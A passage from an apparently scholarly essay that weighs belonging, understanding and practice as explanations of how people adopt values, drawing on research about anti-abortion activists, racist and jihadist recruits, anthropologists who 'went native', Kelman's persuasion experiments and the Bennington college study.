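The other 57% presumably opposed abortion already, so their friends' influence can explain why they became active but not why they held that view. The 43% who were undecided or on the other side are better evidence for the belonging view, because they took up a moral position they had not held before. Some activists changed much more than one opinion, with one in five finding religious faith while joining the movement or afterwards.

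Munson also studied people who had not become activists, an advantage over most research on religious converts. The activists were more likely than the others to have been at a turning point in their lives when they met the movement, so a friend's invitation alone may often not have been enough.

It is harder to tell why newcomers changed their minds. One woman first attended a legislative hearing because a doctor she trusted urged her to go. She may have wanted to please the doctor, or she may have assumed that a doctor knew more about abortion than she did. At the hearing she would also have heard arguments she might never have looked for. People can encounter ideas through someone they know and then be persuaded by the ideas themselves.

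The activists' reasons offer some support for this possibility. Munson found that they did not share a single ideology. Some talked about civil rights and protecting the weak, others about personal responsibility or the will of God. If newcomers had just copied one another, their reasons should have been more alike. They may instead have connected the movement's position to something they already cared about, as in Kelman's internalization. But a large movement has many local groups, and each could have taught its members its own reasons.

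Something similar seems to happen in organized racism, a movement much closer to violence. For *Inside Organized Racism*, Blee drew on a national sample of racist activists and interviewed 34 women from the Ku Klux Klan, neo-Nazi skinhead groups and Christian Identity, a racist religious movement. Rinaldo reports, in a short review also titled *Inside Organized Racism*, that most of the women were not overtly racist before they joined. They came in through people they knew and took on the ideology afterwards.

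Adrianne Black, by contrast, said white nationalist recruits often arrived with milder versions of the movement's racism. Both accounts could be right, because a woman who was not overtly racist may still have had prejudices the group could build on. Memory could also mislead these women, since someone who has adopted an extreme ideology may not recognize her earlier, milder prejudice as prejudice.

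### Friends and recruiters in jihadist networks

The best-known argument that company comes before ideology in terrorism is from Marc Sageman, a forensic psychiatrist who had worked with Afghan fighters as a CIA officer. He gathered information on 172 jihadists from court records, news reports and other public sources. He concluded that most had joined in small groups of friends and relatives, and that the friendships had often formed before anyone was involved in jihad. He called such a group a "bunch of guys". According to Penn Press's *Sageman's Deadly "Bunch of Guys"*, he found that poverty, past mental illness, criminal records and brainwashing explained little.

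Most of the men joined while living in a foreign country. Homesick and often unwelcome, they looked for other Muslims in places such as the local mosque and grew closer to the friends they made there. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Understanding Terror Networks* describes how they became fanatics who longed for martyrdom while cut off from the rest of society. Sageman nevertheless held that the choice to embrace violence was entirely their own.

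In *Understanding Terror Networks*, a critical review of Sageman's book, Pinkley (2005) points out limits that Sageman admitted. The men Sageman could find information about were not representative of the rest, and he had no control group. Many homesick students must have made close friends at a mosque without joining a terrorist network, so his findings have the same exposure problem as counts of religious converts' friends. Sageman also left out Muslims who had gone to fight in Kashmir, Chechnya, Afghanistan or Bosnia, although many terrorists joined al-Qaeda through such wars.

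Pinkley also objected to Sageman's account of where the idea of jihad came from. Sageman thought groups of friends decided on their own to join, and he had read no accounts of al-Qaeda recruiters lurking in mosques. But he also wrote that people had trouble joining if they didn't know anyone in the movement, and that cities such as Hamburg, Milan and Montreal produced many jihadists because members there could act as brokers. Pinkley argued that these brokers were recruiters who guided the groups.

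The disagreement matters because close friends could become devoted to almost anything. Loyalty may explain why they all made the same choice, but it can't explain why they chose jihad rather than a charity or a football club. A broker supplies the idea of jihad, but he is also another person whose approval the group might want.

### What recruits believed beforehand

Many recruits knew at least some of the ideas before they met anyone violent. The Tony Blair Institute studied the lives of 100 jihadis and found that 51 had links to non-violent Islamist movements before they joined violent ones. Many of them may already have wanted an Islamic state and changed their minds only about how to achieve it. Accepting violence is a serious moral change, but a smaller one than adopting the whole outlook from nothing. These links are consistent with either view, because a man with friends in the Muslim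 Brotherhood has heard its ideas and enjoys its members' company.

The institute found that 65% of the jihadis spent time in prison during their careers, and that future recruits encountered the ideology there. Prisoners don't choose their cellmates, so selection is less of a problem than in a mosque or a club. But if a prisoner hears a doctrine from the men he eats with every day, it is again hard to separate the influence of the ideas from that of the company.

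It is also unclear how much doctrine recruits knew. Among the jihadis in the institute's sample, degrees in science, technology, engineering, mathematics and medicine were twice as common as degrees in Islamic studies. This is weak evidence that recruits were ignorant of their religion, because people can learn doctrine outside a university. Without figures for similar men who did not become jihadis, we also can't tell whether the share with Islamic studies degrees was unusually high. A recruit can also be moved by a single claim that takes little theology to accept, such as that he has a duty to defend Muslims under attack, and a test of religious knowledge would miss that belief.

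Families teach children values and form attachments with them from the start. Zych and Nasaescu (2022), in *Is radicalization a family issue?*, combined 33 studies of 148,081 adults and adolescents. They measured associations as *z*, which is almost the same as a correlation at values this small. Radicalization was more common among people whose parents had taught them bias and mistrust towards other cultures (0.27) and among people with extremist relatives (0.26). Family conflict had a weaker association (0.11), and people from more committed families were only slightly less radical (−0.06).

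What a family believes therefore seems to matter more than how close it is. But the two-step view could explain the same figures. If closeness makes children more willing to accept what their parents teach, it should make the children of extremists more extreme and the children of tolerant parents more tolerant. Across all families, these effects would largely cancel out. To test this, researchers would have to measure closeness separately in extremist families. Zych and Nasaescu also warned that they had few studies of each factor, that most of the studies had a high risk of bias, and that they couldn't tell causes from correlates.

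### Needs, narratives and networks

The psychologist Arie Kruglanski and his colleagues give both ideas and company a place. Their model has three parts:

- **Need:** a person wants to matter and to have others' respect, particularly after a humiliation or a loss.
- **Narrative:** an ideology presents violence for a cause as a way to matter.
- **Network:** other people accept the narrative and honour those who act on it.

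Suppose a man loses his job and feels worthless. He might watch videos that praise fighters as heroes and then look for people who agree, or he might make friends with people who admire the fighters and hear about them that way.

A need for significance also differs from a need to belong, because it doesn't require company. A man with no friends could feel significant by seeing himself as the defender of millions of strangers. If recruits want significance, some could adopt an ideology without making any friends.

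Wolfowicz, Litmanovitz and colleagues (2021), in *Cognitive and behavioral radicalization*, describe experiments on radicalization. In one group of experiments, whose participants included imprisoned terrorists in Sri Lanka and the Philippines, feeling insignificant made people more uncertain and increased their need for definite answers. An ideology with a clear enemy and a clear duty can provide such answers. In two other experiments, by Pfundmair and Wetherell, people who were socially excluded became more willing to join a radical group and to act violently for it, as the belonging view predicts.

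An experiment by Thomas and colleagues fits the two-step view better. Interacting with peers influenced whether people chose radical or non-radical solutions to a political problem, but choosing a radical one depended on whether they already thought radical action could be legitimate. Peers seem to have led people to apply a belief they already held, rather than giving them a new one.

Because the researchers controlled what people experienced, these experiments are better evidence of cause than interviews with former recruits. But they measured what people said they would do or which option they picked, and the feeling of rejection may fade within hours, so they can't show that exclusion leads people to adopt an ideology and keep it.

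### What goes with radicalization in surveys

Wolfowicz and colleagues also made the largest comparison of possible causes. They combined 127 studies from democratic countries, with 206 samples and 1,302 estimates of how strongly different factors are associated with radicalization. They separated radical attitudes (supporting or justifying political violence) from radical intentions (being willing to take part) and radical behaviour.

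Radical attitudes are much more common than radical violence. In large surveys, about 5% of people say terrorism may be justified, and fewer than 1% of people with radical attitudes ever act on them. In a city of 100,000, that would be about 5,000 people with radical attitudes and fewer than 50 who became violent.

The table gives the average correlations for four factors, with the number of estimates in brackets. A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Wolfowicz and colleagues call correlations between 0.10 and 0.30 small and those between 0.30 and 0.50 moderate.

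| Factor | Radical attitudes | Radical intentions | Radical behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low social integration | 0.20 (21) | 0.18 (9) | 0.11 (2) |
| Deviant peers | 0.17 (12) | No average | 0.30 (4) |
| Perceived injustice | 0.08 (8) | 0.28 (13) | 0.15 (3) |
| Radical attitudes | Not applicable | 0.48 (12) | 0.30 (11) |

The small figures for social integration count against the simple idea that people radicalize because they have nowhere else to belong. Radical attitudes were also only weakly correlated with a lack of social contact (0.16) and with support from other people (−0.12). Most lonely people evidently don't come to favour political violence.

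But "integration" in these studies means attachment to the society a person lives in, not to a radical group. Someone who feels no loyalty to their country may still have many close friends, some of them radicals. The figures therefore test whether a lack of belonging drives people towards radical views, not whether people adopt the views of radicals they have grown fond of.

A small correlation can also hide a strong effect on the few people who meet a radical group. Suppose that 2,000 people in a town of 10,000 are isolated, and that one person in 100 in each group meets a recruiter. Half of the 20 isolated people who meet one join, compared with a tenth of the 80 others. Isolation has made joining five times as likely among people who met a recruiter, but its correlation with joining across the whole town is only about 0.04.

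Deviant peers are closer to the kind of company the belonging view describes, although the term covers friends who support or commit other kinds of deviance as well as radicals. Having such peers correlates more strongly with behaviour (0.30) than with attitudes, but one study accounts for most of the difference. When Wolfowicz and colleagues left it out, the correlation with behaviour fell to 0.18, almost the same as the one with attitudes. The difference is therefore weak evidence for the pattern Stroope found in congregations, where friends matter more for conduct than for belief.

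If people adopt values by understanding them, a sense of injustice might matter, since it is a belief about the world. It had little relationship with radical attitudes but a stronger one with radical intentions. Identification with an ethnic, religious or national group followed the same pattern, with a correlation of 0.07 for attitudes and 0.25 for intentions. Beliefs and attachments both seem to matter more for what people are willing to do than for what they approve of. Part of this difference may come from the questions, since saying you would fight for your group also expresses loyalty to it.

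The strongest correlate of radical intentions was identity fusion, the feeling that the boundary between oneself and a group has disappeared. Its correlation was 0.52, slightly higher than that of radical attitudes. This is the review's best evidence that attachment matters, but it comes from only three samples totaling 650 people. Fusion may also follow from ideology, because a doctrine can teach people that they and their fellow believers share one fate.

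General religious devotion had a correlation of only 0.05 with radical attitudes, which was not statistically significant. Beliefs about groups correlated much more strongly, including the belief that one's own group is superior (0.34) and the belief that another group threatens its survival (0.35). People could learn such beliefs from an ideology or adopt them out of loyalty to a group, so these correlations don't show which came first.

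The largest correlation with radical behaviour was with previous imprisonment (0.63, from two estimates), and neither rival view explains it. A criminal history also had a moderate correlation (0.35). Sageman had concluded that criminal records mattered little, but his sample contained only jihadists, so he couldn't compare them with other people. Some violent radicals may already have been willing to break the law before they found a cause that gave them a reason to. They could take part in an extremist group's violence without adopting its values.

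The review can't show what causes what, because researchers surveyed people only once in 186 of the 206 samples. Radicals may have chosen friends who already agreed with them, and taking part in violence may harden people's attitudes. In nine samples, researchers followed people over time, but the intervals were short. Only 12 samples compared terrorists with the general population or with non-violent radicals, so most of the figures describe people who will never commit an attack. A single survey also misses people who have left a group but kept its ideas.

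### Radicalization online and alone

People can read a movement's material online without meeting any of its members, so the internet can help separate the influence of ideas from that of company. Sageman thought that jihadist websites did little by themselves and that people radicalized by talking to one another in forums and chat rooms. If he was right, online radicalization still depends on company.

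His evidence was thin. *Jihad Dramatically Transformed?*, a critique of his argument, points out that he relied on six cases. It also notes that forums and websites could both radicalize people, so evidence about one doesn't show that the other has no effect.

Based on the figures from Wolfowicz and colleagues, content seems to matter at least as much as conversation for attitudes. Radical attitudes correlated at 0.26 with passive exposure to radical material, 0.17 with deviant peers, 0.11 with posting radical or political content, and 0.06 with time spent online. Radical behaviour correlated at 0.31 with online contact with other radicals, but this figure came from only two estimates.

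Selection could explain all of these numbers, since sympathizers seek out a movement's videos and people planning violence have reasons to contact its supporters. A stronger test would show similar people different material and follow their views for months, but researchers could hardly do this with real extremist propaganda. The chatbot experiments on conspiracy theories come closest, but they dealt mainly with beliefs about facts.

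Online company may also provide the approval on which the belonging view depends. A man who posts a threat on a forum can receive dozens of admiring replies within an hour. Praise from strangers wouldn't satisfy his need to belong, but it could reward him for posting, and he might form closer friendships there. Wolfowicz and colleagues note that online ties have not fully replaced meetings in person, contrary to Sageman's prediction. However, their review covers studies only up to March 2020, and online life has changed a great deal since then.

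Lone attacks do not prove that ideology is enough to radicalize someone, because the attacker may have had plenty of contact with others beforehand. In a study by Clemmow and colleagues, 64% of 125 lone-actor terrorists had told others that they intended to hurt people, compared with 12.7% of the general population. This does not mean that the people they told supported them.

Even a man who told nobody could have been seeking approval, whether from a movement he expected to celebrate him after his death or from people he had only read about. To show that ideas alone had changed him, researchers would need evidence that he adopted the ideology before he had any such audience in mind. Dated posts and messages could help by showing whether his views changed before or after other people began to praise them.

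## Going native: people who learn a group's values from inside it

Anthropologists, officials on secondment and undercover police officers may live among a group's members for years because their job is to understand the group. Unlike most converts and recruits, who want something from the group, they don't mean to join, and their employers expect them to come back. If understanding a set of values tends to make people hold them, many of these outsiders should adopt the group's values.

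People who join a group to observe it are not a perfect test of whether understanding alone changes values, because few people can live with a group for a year without making friends in it. They usually also have to do what its members do. An anthropologist who studies hunters goes hunting, and an undercover officer in a protest group goes to its protests. Practice is therefore another possible cause. People may come to hold an outlook because they have acted on it day after day, whether or not anyone argued for it or praised them.

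### A colonial phrase and a professional taboo

The first Europeans to "go native" in North America often did so to survive, copying the food, clothing and transport of their aboriginal neighbours. By the nineteenth century, according to Wall's entry *Going Native*, most people who imitated them were only "playing Indian". Members of fraternal orders wore aboriginal dress at initiations, and Boy Scouts later held council rings. A few people went further, such as the conservationist Grey Owl, who became famous in the 1930s under an invented Indian identity.

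Wall thinks these later enthusiasts understood aboriginal cultures less well than the people who went native in earlier centuries. Many admired an imaginary Indian who was innocent and close to nature. People can evidently identify with a group they misunderstand, but they may then take on their own fantasy of it.

Anthropologists occasionally lost themselves in the cultures they studied, and textbooks have long warned social scientists against it. According to *Beyond Belief* (2013), fieldworkers are supposed to take the native's point of view, but only "to figure out what the devil they think they are up to." Similarly, an essay in Frequencies, an online collection on spirituality, says students learn to see another culture's outlook as equally valid and must then step back from it. In *Dreams from a Saint*, whose subtitle mentions "the temptation to believe", Ewing (1994) examined the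 taboo against going native through dreams she had during fieldwork among Sufi saints in Pakistan.

Some feminist researchers reject the reasoning behind the taboo. They point out that women who study women's lives are already insiders, and that many still analyse those lives critically. In *Political Activist As Participant Observer*, Thorne (1979) describes studying the American draft resistance movement of the 1960s while taking part as a committed activist. She faced conflicts of loyalty but still produced sociological research.

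The objection seems right about analysis. But the taboo on going native still affects what fieldworkers can tell us about changing values, because it gives them a professional reason not to change, or not to admit it. Thorne's case has a different limitation, since someone who already supports a movement can't show whether studying it wins people over.

### An anthropologist among London's magicians

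In the 1980s Tanya Luhrmann, then a young American anthropologist, set out to learn how people in modern London came to believe in magic. In *magic*, Luhrmann (2011) recalls joining their groups, reading their books and taking part in their rituals. She spent almost every night of fourteen months with magicians, according to International Times' *Persuasions of the Witch’s Craft by Tania Lurhmann*. Two groups, including a witches' coven, initiated her. The magicians were part of ordinary society. A 1989 review of her book in The New York Review of Books mentions teachers, librarians, a nurse, an electrician and a lawyer in a single group.

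Much of the training was solitary. For thirty minutes a day over nine months, she did exercises a teacher had set. In one, she looked carefully round a room, shut her eyes, rebuilt the room in her imagination and then checked what she had missed. In others, she went for an imaginary walk with an imaginary companion, or travelled to an ideal room until she knew the way by heart.

After about a year, her mental images seemed sharper and lasted longer. One night she stayed up late reading a magician's book about Arthurian Britain. She woke the next morning and saw six druids standing against the window, beckoning to her. She shot out of bed and they were gone. She did not think they had been there in the flesh, but she remembers seeing them as distinctly as the notebook in which she recorded them.

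The exercises and the book seem to have been enough to produce her vision, with nobody there to approve of it and no argument given for it. But the group had supplied the exercises and taught her what sort of thing a magician might see.

### Interpretive drift

Luhrmann concluded that newcomers seldom decide to believe in magic. Their way of interpreting events changes slowly, often without their intending or noticing it, until magical explanations seem natural. She called this interpretive drift. Newcomers typically start practising for some other reason, such as curiosity. Practice brings vivid experiences that make magical ideas seem meaningful, and newcomers begin to see ordinary events in magical terms before they come to believe in magic, if they ever do.

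Part of the process is learning to count more things as evidence. A magician who performs a ritual to do with water may take a burst pipe the next day as confirmation, or a friend in tears. Suppose a beginner counts only one kind of event as a success, and it has a 10% chance of happening in any given week. The ritual will seem to work one week in ten. An experienced magician who has learned to recognize ten kinds of event, each with the same 10% chance and independent of the others, will see at least one in 65% of weeks (1 − 0.9¹⁰), even though the events themselves are no more frequent. Magicians also tend to remember the successes and forget the failures.

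Drift is awkward for the understanding view. Coming to understand magic better did help persuade the magicians, but it did so by making weak evidence look strong. Drift is also a problem for the two-step view, which expects people to perceive a value accurately before they accept it, because many magicians never settled what they were accepting. They felt no need to say whether magic was literally true, and some said they practised it mainly for personal enrichment.

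Belief in magic is mainly a belief about how the world works, so its spread is only indirect evidence about how people adopt values. But values could drift in a similar way. A woman who lodges with a religious family might keep the family's day of rest out of politeness, come to enjoy the quiet, and a year later feel that a shop open on that day is an intrusion. No one has persuaded her that rest is sacred, and the family may not have noticed that she was keeping the day.

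### What happened to Luhrmann's own beliefs

Luhrmann understood the magicians' ideas, spent her evenings with them and did their exercises, but she wrote in her book, "I never have and do not now 'believe' in magic." This was even though she had a prior leaning, having told herself stories every night as a child about a secret character with a silver circlet. In a 1989 New York Times review quoted in The American Conservative's *Do Ideas Create Realities?*, Philip Zaleski wrote that she felt "vital and electric" after rituals and called herself "hooked".

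Zaleski put this down largely to her career, and quoted her remark that "I stood to lose credibility and career by adherence." If he was right, belonging did affect the outcome, but the group that mattered was her profession. Outside ties alone can't explain the difference, since the magicians also had jobs and friends in ordinary London. But a nurse who privately believes in magic can go on nursing, while an anthropologist who says she believes in it may lose the respect of the people who judge her work.

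The remark is only part of a longer passage, and fear for a career better explains why someone would avoid professing a belief than why she wouldn't hold it. Luhrmann also had another explanation for what she saw, which was that the exercises had trained her to attend to mental images until some of them seemed to come from outside. A magician who saw druids, by contrast, had a framework in which they might really appear.

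Luhrmann did change her mind about how to explain belief in magic. In an interview, *The anthropology of mind* (Luhrmann and Fortier, 2017), she says she had expected to explain it through stories and interpretation alone. After her own experience, she decided that an explanation also had to cover what believers see and feel. She describes a similar change in her supervisor, Stephen Hugh-Jones, who took the hallucinogen ayahuasca during fieldwork in Amazonia. He saw London double-decker buses and then spirits, and the experience permanently changed his explanation of why people believe in spirits. Both anthropologists learned how things look to believers, which is the deepest of the three kinds of understanding. Luhrmann does not report that the experience made either of them a believer.

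### Practice as a rival explanation

Luhrmann went on to study American evangelicals who expect God to talk to them. Newcomers said God didn't talk to them, but after some months a few could recognize his voice as they would their mother's on the telephone. Their church had taught them to treat certain thoughts as his and to practise talking with him, for example by asking which shirt to wear. Luhrmann calls this a "let's pretend" spirituality in *Reconstructing belief*, published in The Immanent Frame. If a worshipper thinks God chose the blue shirt but it is in the wash, they probably imagined the answer and can try again the next day.

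These people already wanted to believe, so their progress can't show what practice would do to someone indifferent. Luhrmann's *On Anthropological Findings* describes an experiment that addresses part of this problem. She and her colleagues randomly assigned more than a hundred people either to practise prayer or to hear lectures on the gospels. The people who prayed were more likely to report vivid mental images, unusual sensory experiences and intense spiritual experiences. They also reported that God seemed more like a person, that they had more contact with him and that they felt his presence more strongly.

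People were randomly assigned to pray or attend lectures, so earlier enthusiasm can't explain the difference. Praying had a larger effect on how real God felt than learning content from the lectures did. But these results concern experience, and a person can feel God's presence more strongly without changing their values.

Defenders of the understanding view could argue that the experiment supports them. If practice shows people how the world looks to a believer, it may be the best way to understand one, and lectures may fail because they teach only the doctrine. That is plausible, but these defenders would have to give up the idea that people change because they find the reasons good, since someone who prays daily and begins to sense a presence has not been given a better argument for God's existence.

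The belonging view can also explain some of the evidence, since groups choose the exercises and usually praise those who do well at them. But a person can learn to want an activity because it feels good, even without praise. Luhrmann enjoyed the rituals, and one magician complained that away from the group "everything gets so dull and uninspired." He may have missed his friends, or the candles, robes and imaginary journeys. Similarly, the man in the commune might come to like mending even if no one had ever admired his coat.

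Practice has its own selection problem, because it suits some people better than others, and those who keep practising may be those for whom it worked early on. Luhrmann used a questionnaire on absorption, the tendency to get caught up in one's imagination, with items such as whether people like watching clouds change shape. People with higher scores were more likely to enjoy praying and to feel that God was present. She once thought such differences had little to do with who joined a religion, but by the time of her interview with Fortier she thought they played some part, probably a larger one in small religions that demand effort.

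### Evans-Pritchard and the poison oracle

The British anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard began studying the Azande of central Africa in the 1920s. They talked about witchcraft every day and consulted a poison oracle before doing anything risky. Students often asked him whether he had come to accept these ideas. In *Some Reminiscences and Reflections on Fieldwork*, he answered that he accepted them, and "in a kind of way" believed them, while he was among the Azande, but rejected them in his own culture.

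He gave practical reasons for this. No one could have a sensible conversation with the Azande while treating witchcraft as a delusion, and no one would hunt or travel with him unless he could produce a verdict from the oracle that witchcraft did not threaten the trip. He therefore ran his life by the oracle, and he thought that anyone who has to act as though he believed ends up believing, or half-believing "as one acts". *Evans-Pritchard and the Witch* (Beach Combing, 2017) quotes a passage from his book on the Azande in which he went for a walk around midnight and saw a bright light moving behind his servants' huts. He wrote that he had once "seen witchcraft on its path".

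Belonging also played a part. He said that fieldworkers seek their hosts' company and would sink into "disorientated craziness" without it. His half-belief therefore fits both explanations, and it ended when he went home. It resembles what Kelman called identification, but it may have depended on consulting oracles rather than on his relationship with his hosts, since people in Oxford did not ask an oracle before going out.

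Fieldwork also changed Evans-Pritchard in deeper ways. He later lived among the Nuer, who cared as much about cattle as the Azande did about witchcraft. He acquired his own herd, partly so that the Nuer would accept him, and learned what cows meant to them by tending cows beside them. He said that African peoples taught him courage, endurance, patience, resignation and forbearance, and that he learned more about the nature of God from the Nuer than he had at home.

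The same man, using the same methods, kept some of what he had learned and left the rest behind, seemingly because of what he already believed. He pointed out that his own culture had taught him that God exists and witchcraft does not. Zande belief in witchcraft therefore fitted nothing else in his life, but the Nuer could deepen a belief he already had. This is internalization in Kelman's sense, and it modestly supports the two-step view, because good understanding and close company produced lasting change only where the new outlook fitted the old. However, the evidence is one man's recollection, and he admitted that he could not say why, other than by faith, one should accept God and not witchcraft.

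### Fieldworkers who changed and fieldworkers who did not

The anthropologist Fiona Bowie, in *Belief or Experience?* (2005), describes three ways fieldworkers respond when another people's religion challenges their view of the world. Some broaden their outlook to include the new experience, some go native, and some reject the experience and defend their earlier beliefs. Four of her examples and three other researchers appear below.

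| Researcher | What they took part in | What they came to believe |
|---|---|---|
| Paul Stoller | Sought initiation as a sorcerer among the Songhay of Niger | That he had occult powers and that other sorcerers could harm him |
| John Messenger | Lived on an Irish island where people respected fairies | That a leprechaun had joined his household and followed him back to America |
| Jeanne Favret-Saada | Trained in Normandy with an "unwitcher", who helps the bewitched | That witchcraft was real in its effects, and helped heirs take control of family property |
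| Eric de Rosny | Trained as a traditional healer in Cameroon | That the healers' powers were real; he remained a Jesuit priest |
| E. E. Evans-Pritchard | Ran his affairs by the Zande oracle | In witchcraft, half-heartedly, while he was there |
| Tanya Luhrmann | Joined magical groups in London | Not in magic, by her own account |
| David Snow | Took part in an American Buddhist movement | He called himself a "nominal convert" |

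Taking part in a group's practices doesn't distinguish the fieldworkers who came to share its beliefs from those who didn't. Stoller, Favret-Saada and de Rosny all sought training from specialists, but only Stoller came away believing much as a sorcerer would. He had also been involved with the Songhay for over seventeen years, far longer than most fieldworkers. His belief was evidently sincere, because he fled Niger when he thought a sorcerer he had once angered would use her powers against him. Messenger's sincerity is less certain, because Bowie suspects he may have been joking.

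Close contact doesn't distinguish researchers who convert from those who don't. Snow, who didn't convert, went to about three meetings a week, took telephone calls from members at all hours, went out recruiting with them and gave his own testimony when they asked for it. Snow and Phillips remark that a participant observer can easily forget that he is not merely a participant. Snow presumably had some friends among the members, so his case suggests that contact and friendship may be necessary for conversion but not sufficient. He also had a study to finish, and may have given his testimony only for the sake of the research.

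Fieldworkers can approve of a group, sympathize with it and study it for years without coming to share its beliefs, even when they want to. In a story Bowie recounts, a village elder in Papua New Guinea asked an anthropologist whether he believed in the ancestors. Missionaries were pressing the elder to become a Christian, and he feared going to hell if he chose wrongly. The anthropologist respected the man and his traditions and would have loved to reassure him, but felt obliged to answer no.

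The commitments fieldworkers brought with them explain more of the pattern, because an outsider who can explain an experience in familiar terms doesn't need the group's explanation. De Rosny could fit the healers' powers into a Catholic view of the world, so he never had to choose between them. Favret-Saada had an explanation of witchcraft that her fellow scholars could accept. James Clifton saw a huge eagle attack him when he met a Native American wizard, but later decided that the old man had kept him waiting in the sun until he was dehydrated and suggestible.

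This is still guesswork, because Bowie chose her cases to illustrate different reactions and most of them concern spirits and sorcery. An anthropologist's colleagues might think her foolish for believing in druids, but they would hardly object if she became more patient or more generous to her relatives. Fieldworkers may adopt such values more easily, and with less comment.

### Seconded officials and undercover officers

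The same question applies to more ordinary values, such as officials' support for closer European union. An official on loan from a national ministry to the European Commission may work for years beside colleagues who favour it. If such officials return more supportive than their colleagues at home, their time at the Commission may have changed their views, or those who already supported closer union may have been keener to go.

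Suppose 70% of returning officials support closer union, but only 50% of those who never went do. If 68% of the returning officials already supported it before they left, their service can explain at most two of the twenty points, unless the two groups would have changed differently anyway. A survey taken only after their return would suggest a much larger effect. Even if serving did change their views, we wouldn't know why, because the officials would have learned how the Union works, made friends there and spent their days writing its policies.

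Undercover officers differ from other outsiders because the people they live with don't know they are police. An officer has to understand a group well enough to pass as a member, and may get more daily approval from its members than from his own force. If belonging matters most, he should be most likely to adopt the group's values when he has close friends in it and little contact with home. If understanding matters most, an analyst who reads the group's material at headquarters should change nearly as much. If practice matters most, the risk should depend on how much of the group's work the officer does.

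A change of loyalty is easy to mistake for a change of values. An officer who falls in love with an activist might warn her of a raid while still thinking her politics absurd. He has gone native only if he cares about her cause even when she is not involved.

### The missing base rate

Stories of fieldworkers who came to share the beliefs of the people they studied show that such change is possible, but not that understanding a group tends to produce it, because no one knows how many people come to understand a group well and don't change. Suppose that ten fieldworkers change and each writes a book about it. The same ten books would exist whether 20 people had done fieldwork, in which case half of them changed, or 20,000 had, in which case one in 2,000 did.

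The number who changed is uncertain too. Anthropologists rarely say what they believe, as Bowie found when she sent questions to about twenty who study religion. One of them, Natalie Tobert, had long been involved with shamanic practices but did not mention any personal experience in her master's dissertation. She didn't think such openness was useful when presenting work to academics. Another, Simon Coleman, studied conservative evangelicals in Sweden, and some people took him for a sympathizer merely because he did not condemn them. Researchers who get that reaction have good reason to keep any real sympathies to themselves.

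Evans-Pritchard thought that the people anthropologists study can transform them "in a subtle kind of way", and that a sensitive person could hardly avoid it. If he was right, many fieldworkers who look unchanged have adopted something from the people they studied without noticing. Asking them wouldn't be enough to find out. Researchers would need a record of the fieldworkers' views before they left, and a comparison with similar people who stayed at home, since most people's values shift somewhat over several years.

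Those who remain outsiders leave even less of a trace. In *Nichiren Shoshu Academy in America*, Parks (1980) reports on the Buddhist movement that Snow had studied. Parks regularly attended its meetings during research from 1976 to 1979 but never joined, and mentions not joining only in half a sentence of a footnote.

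## Whether adopted values last after the group is gone

Evans-Pritchard's half-belief in witchcraft ended when he left the Azande, but he kept what he had learned from the Nuer. This difference suggests a way to test why people hold adopted values. A value held to keep a relationship should fade when the relationship ends, while one held for reasons should survive because the reasons haven't changed.

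In practice the test is harder to apply. People who lose one group usually find other company, which may support the value or weaken it. They may also hear a convincing argument against it. In Kelman's theory, people drop even an internalized value if they stop thinking it serves their other values. Researchers therefore need to know what else changed in a person's life, as well as whether the value lasted.

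### Kelman's experiment

In Kelman's 1958 experiment, Black first-year college students each heard one of four recorded interviews about an aspect of the Supreme Court's 1954 decision on school segregation. One speaker had power over things the students needed, one was someone they would want a relationship with, and one was expert and trustworthy. The fourth, included for comparison, was none of these.

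The students then answered three questionnaires: the first under the speaker's surveillance, the second with the speaker in mind but not watching, and the third with the speaker neither watching nor in mind. The table shows when students expressed the opinions they had taken from each speaker.

| Speaker | Watching and in mind | In mind only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful | Yes | No | No |
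| Attractive | Yes | Yes | No |
| Credible | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The students who heard the attractive speaker sincerely agreed, since they gave the same opinions when the speaker couldn't see their answers. But those opinions depended on thinking about the speaker, as the belonging view would predict for a value that rests on a relationship.

The credible speaker's success only partly supports the understanding view. Students may have kept that speaker's opinions because they trusted an expert, without understanding the issue any better. An opinion taken from one recording is also very different from a value that guides someone's life.

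A second experiment, from 1960, came closer to testing the effect of reasons. Participants heard a message in favour of a new science education programme. In one version, Kelman linked support for the programme to groups the listeners liked and opposition to groups they disliked. In the other, he explained how the programme would promote personal responsibility, an important value. Listeners who heard the second version depended less on having the speaker in mind and applied their new opinions more readily to other issues.

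### The Bennington students

The social psychologist Theodore Newcomb studied people who had lived in a group for years. In 1934 he began teaching at Bennington, a new women's college in Vermont. Most of the students came from rich and often conservative families, but few if any of their teachers were conservative, and the Depression had made many Americans interested in radical reform. According to Converse's memoir *Theodore Mead Newcomb* (1994), students became steadily more liberal during college. The students most involved in college life and most respected by other students changed the most.

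Class notes on political attitudes, posted online in 2008, summarize more findings from Alwin, Cohen and Newcomb's 1991 book on the Bennington women. Students became more liberal whichever year they had entered. They tended to name more liberal classmates as their closer friends, and the less conservative students were more likely to be leaders. Students of literature and social science came to differ slightly from students of science and music, but the gap was too small to explain the overall change, so courses about politics can't have been the main cause.

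This looks like good evidence for the belonging view, but the students also heard many arguments for reform outside class, at a time when the news seemed to support them. The link with popularity could also run either way, since students may have become liberal because they wanted respect, or may have won respect because they were liberal.

Many students resisted the group's values. Alwin, Cohen and Newcomb looked again at the students' families. According to the class notes, about 60% of the women with conservative parents stayed Republican, though some of them may have become more liberal than their parents. About 90% of those with liberal parents stayed liberal.

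In about 1960, Newcomb studied the same women again, in middle age. Converse reports that their views had been impressively stable, and that women who had become liberal at college were as stable as those who had arrived liberal. If the converts had held their views only to please people at Bennington, they should have reverted more than women who had brought those views from home.

Graduation is a better test of whether adopted values last than most ways of leaving a group, because students leave on schedule whatever they believe. People who leave a church or a militia have often begun to doubt it first. But friendships can outlast graduation, so students who left the college did not necessarily lose the relationships that might have sustained their values.

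When Newcomb died in 1984, he and the sociologist Duane Alwin were working on a third round of interviews. According to Grantome, a database of research grants, the plan was to telephone about 400 of the women and link their answers to those from the 1930s and 1960s, tracing their politics over about fifty years. But even a record that long can't show by itself why a woman's views stayed the same.

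### Conviction or like-minded company

The women may have kept their views because they had internalized them. A student who came to think poverty was unjust could have gone on thinking so wherever she lived. Or she may have chosen liberal friends and a liberal husband after college, and so still belonged to a group that approved of her views.

In *The Biographical Consequences of Activism* (1989), the sociologist Doug McAdam compared 212 participants in the 1964 Freedom Summer civil rights project with 118 people who had applied but did not take part. Their applications showed that the two groups had been similar beforehand, which makes this a much better comparison than a study of activists alone. According to the class notes, the participants were more politically active afterwards and remained so in the long term. They were also more likely to say that activism had affected their choice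 of career and partner. Those who stayed in contact with other volunteers were the most active.

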